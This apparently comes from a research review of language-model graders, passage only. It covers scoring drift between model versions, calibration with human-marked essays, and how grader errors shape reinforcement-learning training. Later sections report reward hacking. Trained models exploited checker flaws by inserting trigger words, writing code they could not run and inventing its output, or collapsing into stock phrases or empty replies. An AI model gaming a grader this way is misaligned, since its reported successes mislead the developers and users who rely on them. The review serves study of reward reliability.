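| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and the largest was 13% of the scale. Scores moved in opposite directions across successive versions of Sonnet, so knowing that a model was newer would not have predicted whether scores would rise or fall. A school that upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' writing scores fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation with no change in the writing itself.

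Correlation with human marks, a common way to choose a grader, does not measure how harsh the grader is. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. A model can rank essays about as well as another and still give much lower scores.

Averaging repeated calls did not remove the bias either. On four sets of English essays, each with two trained human markers, the best model's average over three calls was less accurate than a second human on three sets. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, errors in repeated verdicts were correlated at 0.66 to 0.97 on one dataset, and going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

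### A fixed set of human-marked answers

A more effective remedy is to keep a set of human-marked answers and run every new grader on it. In the essay audit, the models' typical error was 191 points before adjustment. Subtracting each model's average bias reduced the error to 167 points when the bias was estimated from 10 human-marked essays, and to 160 when it was estimated from 100. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays, which subtracting a constant cannot remove. The adjustment worked much better for comparisons over time. With 100 marked essays for each version, on average it removed the false 133-point decline after the Sonnet upgrade, and a single adjustment would usually be within 13 points of the correct one.

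Detecting a shift takes fewer essays than correcting it. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have revealed four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

Answer checking needs a larger set of answers, because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" carries less information than a score out of 1,000. On 20 wrong answers, the lenient prompt would accept about three more than the strict one, which could be chance, but on 100 it would accept about 15 more, which is too large a difference to be chance. The set should include plenty of wrong answers, since a set drawn from a strong model would contain few and could miss a rise in false accepts. Fiedler's biology results show why it should also include answers from every model under comparison.

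If the evaluators have saved the models' responses, they can also have the new grader mark them all again. This holds old and new models to the same standard without any human marking, although that standard may still be too strict or too lenient.

### Verdicts as training rewards

When developers train a model on a grader's verdicts, grading errors affect what the model learns. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several responses to each question and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every response gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

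Suppose one of eight responses is correct. If the checker wrongly rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the model misses a chance to learn. False rejects like this tend to waste training, especially on hard questions where correct answers are rare. If the checker instead accepts the correct response along with a wrong one, training reinforces both equally, so the false accept teaches the model something wrong.

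False rejects made training less effective in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with different sources of reward. The table shows its accuracy afterwards on two olympiad qualifying exams and on MATH500, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Source of reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.7% | 1.8% | 34.1% |
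| Math-Verify (rules) | 8.9% | 7.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (general) | 19.6% | 15.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 19.8% | 16.6% | 81.2% |
| Tencent's 7B checker (trained) | 17.4% | 16.2% | 80.5% |
| CompassVerifier-7B (trained) | 21.2% | 17.3% | 82.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 21.2% | 17.2% | 83.3% |

All the language models were much better sources of reward than rules, and the differences among them were small. On AIME 2024, CompassVerifier's lead over the two general models was less than half a question out of 30. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B judged only 64% of VerifierBench correctly, compared with 91% for CompassVerifier-32B, yet training on its rewards produced nearly as good a model. Accuracy on the hardest cases seems to matter little when most training responses are easy to judge.

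### How much random error training tolerates

On average, a correct response earns a reward of a and a wrong one earns f, so the learning signal is proportional to a − f, the same factor that shrinks differences between benchmark scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts from this that a model learns more slowly when a − f is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. Experiments on code generation followed this pattern. The type of error also matters. In *Checking the Checkers*, when a − f was 0.3, the model reached 16.0 with mostly false rejects and 14.6 with mostly false accepts, compared with 20.8 for error-free rewards.

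Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment described in the same review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though a − f was still 0.4.

Results from Qwen models need some caution, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, while Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse. It attributes the gain mostly to the model recalling test problems it had seen and adapting to the prompt format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers did not find consistent gains from random rewards. In the reversed-reward experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when half the rewards were reversed, which suggests that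 its progress with 40% reversed did come from the remaining signal.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A grader's errors are usually systematic. If it accepts wrong answers whenever they have a particular feature, training will reward that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained small models with a perfect checker and with versions designed to make particular errors.

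Random errors mostly slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format also mostly slowed it, because the model stopped using that format and then learned normally. Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly every response earned a reward after about 50 steps, and progress stalled.

When the checker accepted any response containing a particular word, the effect on training depended on the word. With "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The model could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. With "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code that it could not run and then made up the output. The checker's initial false-accept rate was a poor predictor of collapse, which could happen even when the rate started very low.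 These errors are artificial and the task is simple, but they isolate the cause, which experiments with real graders cannot do.

Real graders have similar weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3 70B wrongly marked replies consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as correct about 81% of the time on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run with a language-model grader, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty replies. The StudyBench team turned its grader off during training because of this danger.

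The review also describes a training run by Huang and colleagues in which a trained checker's rewards diverged from true accuracy after about 450 steps. The checker had looked more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but it became a worse measure of accuracy once a model was training against it. Liu and colleagues got good results with language-model rewards, so this does not always happen.

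A fixed set of human-marked answers cannot reliably catch such failures, because it contains the kinds of answers that models gave before training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which the share of wrong answers accepted by a checker without reference answers rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked became stronger. Developers who train on a grader's verdicts therefore need people, or a separate checker not used in training, to mark fresh samples of the model's responses as training proceeds.
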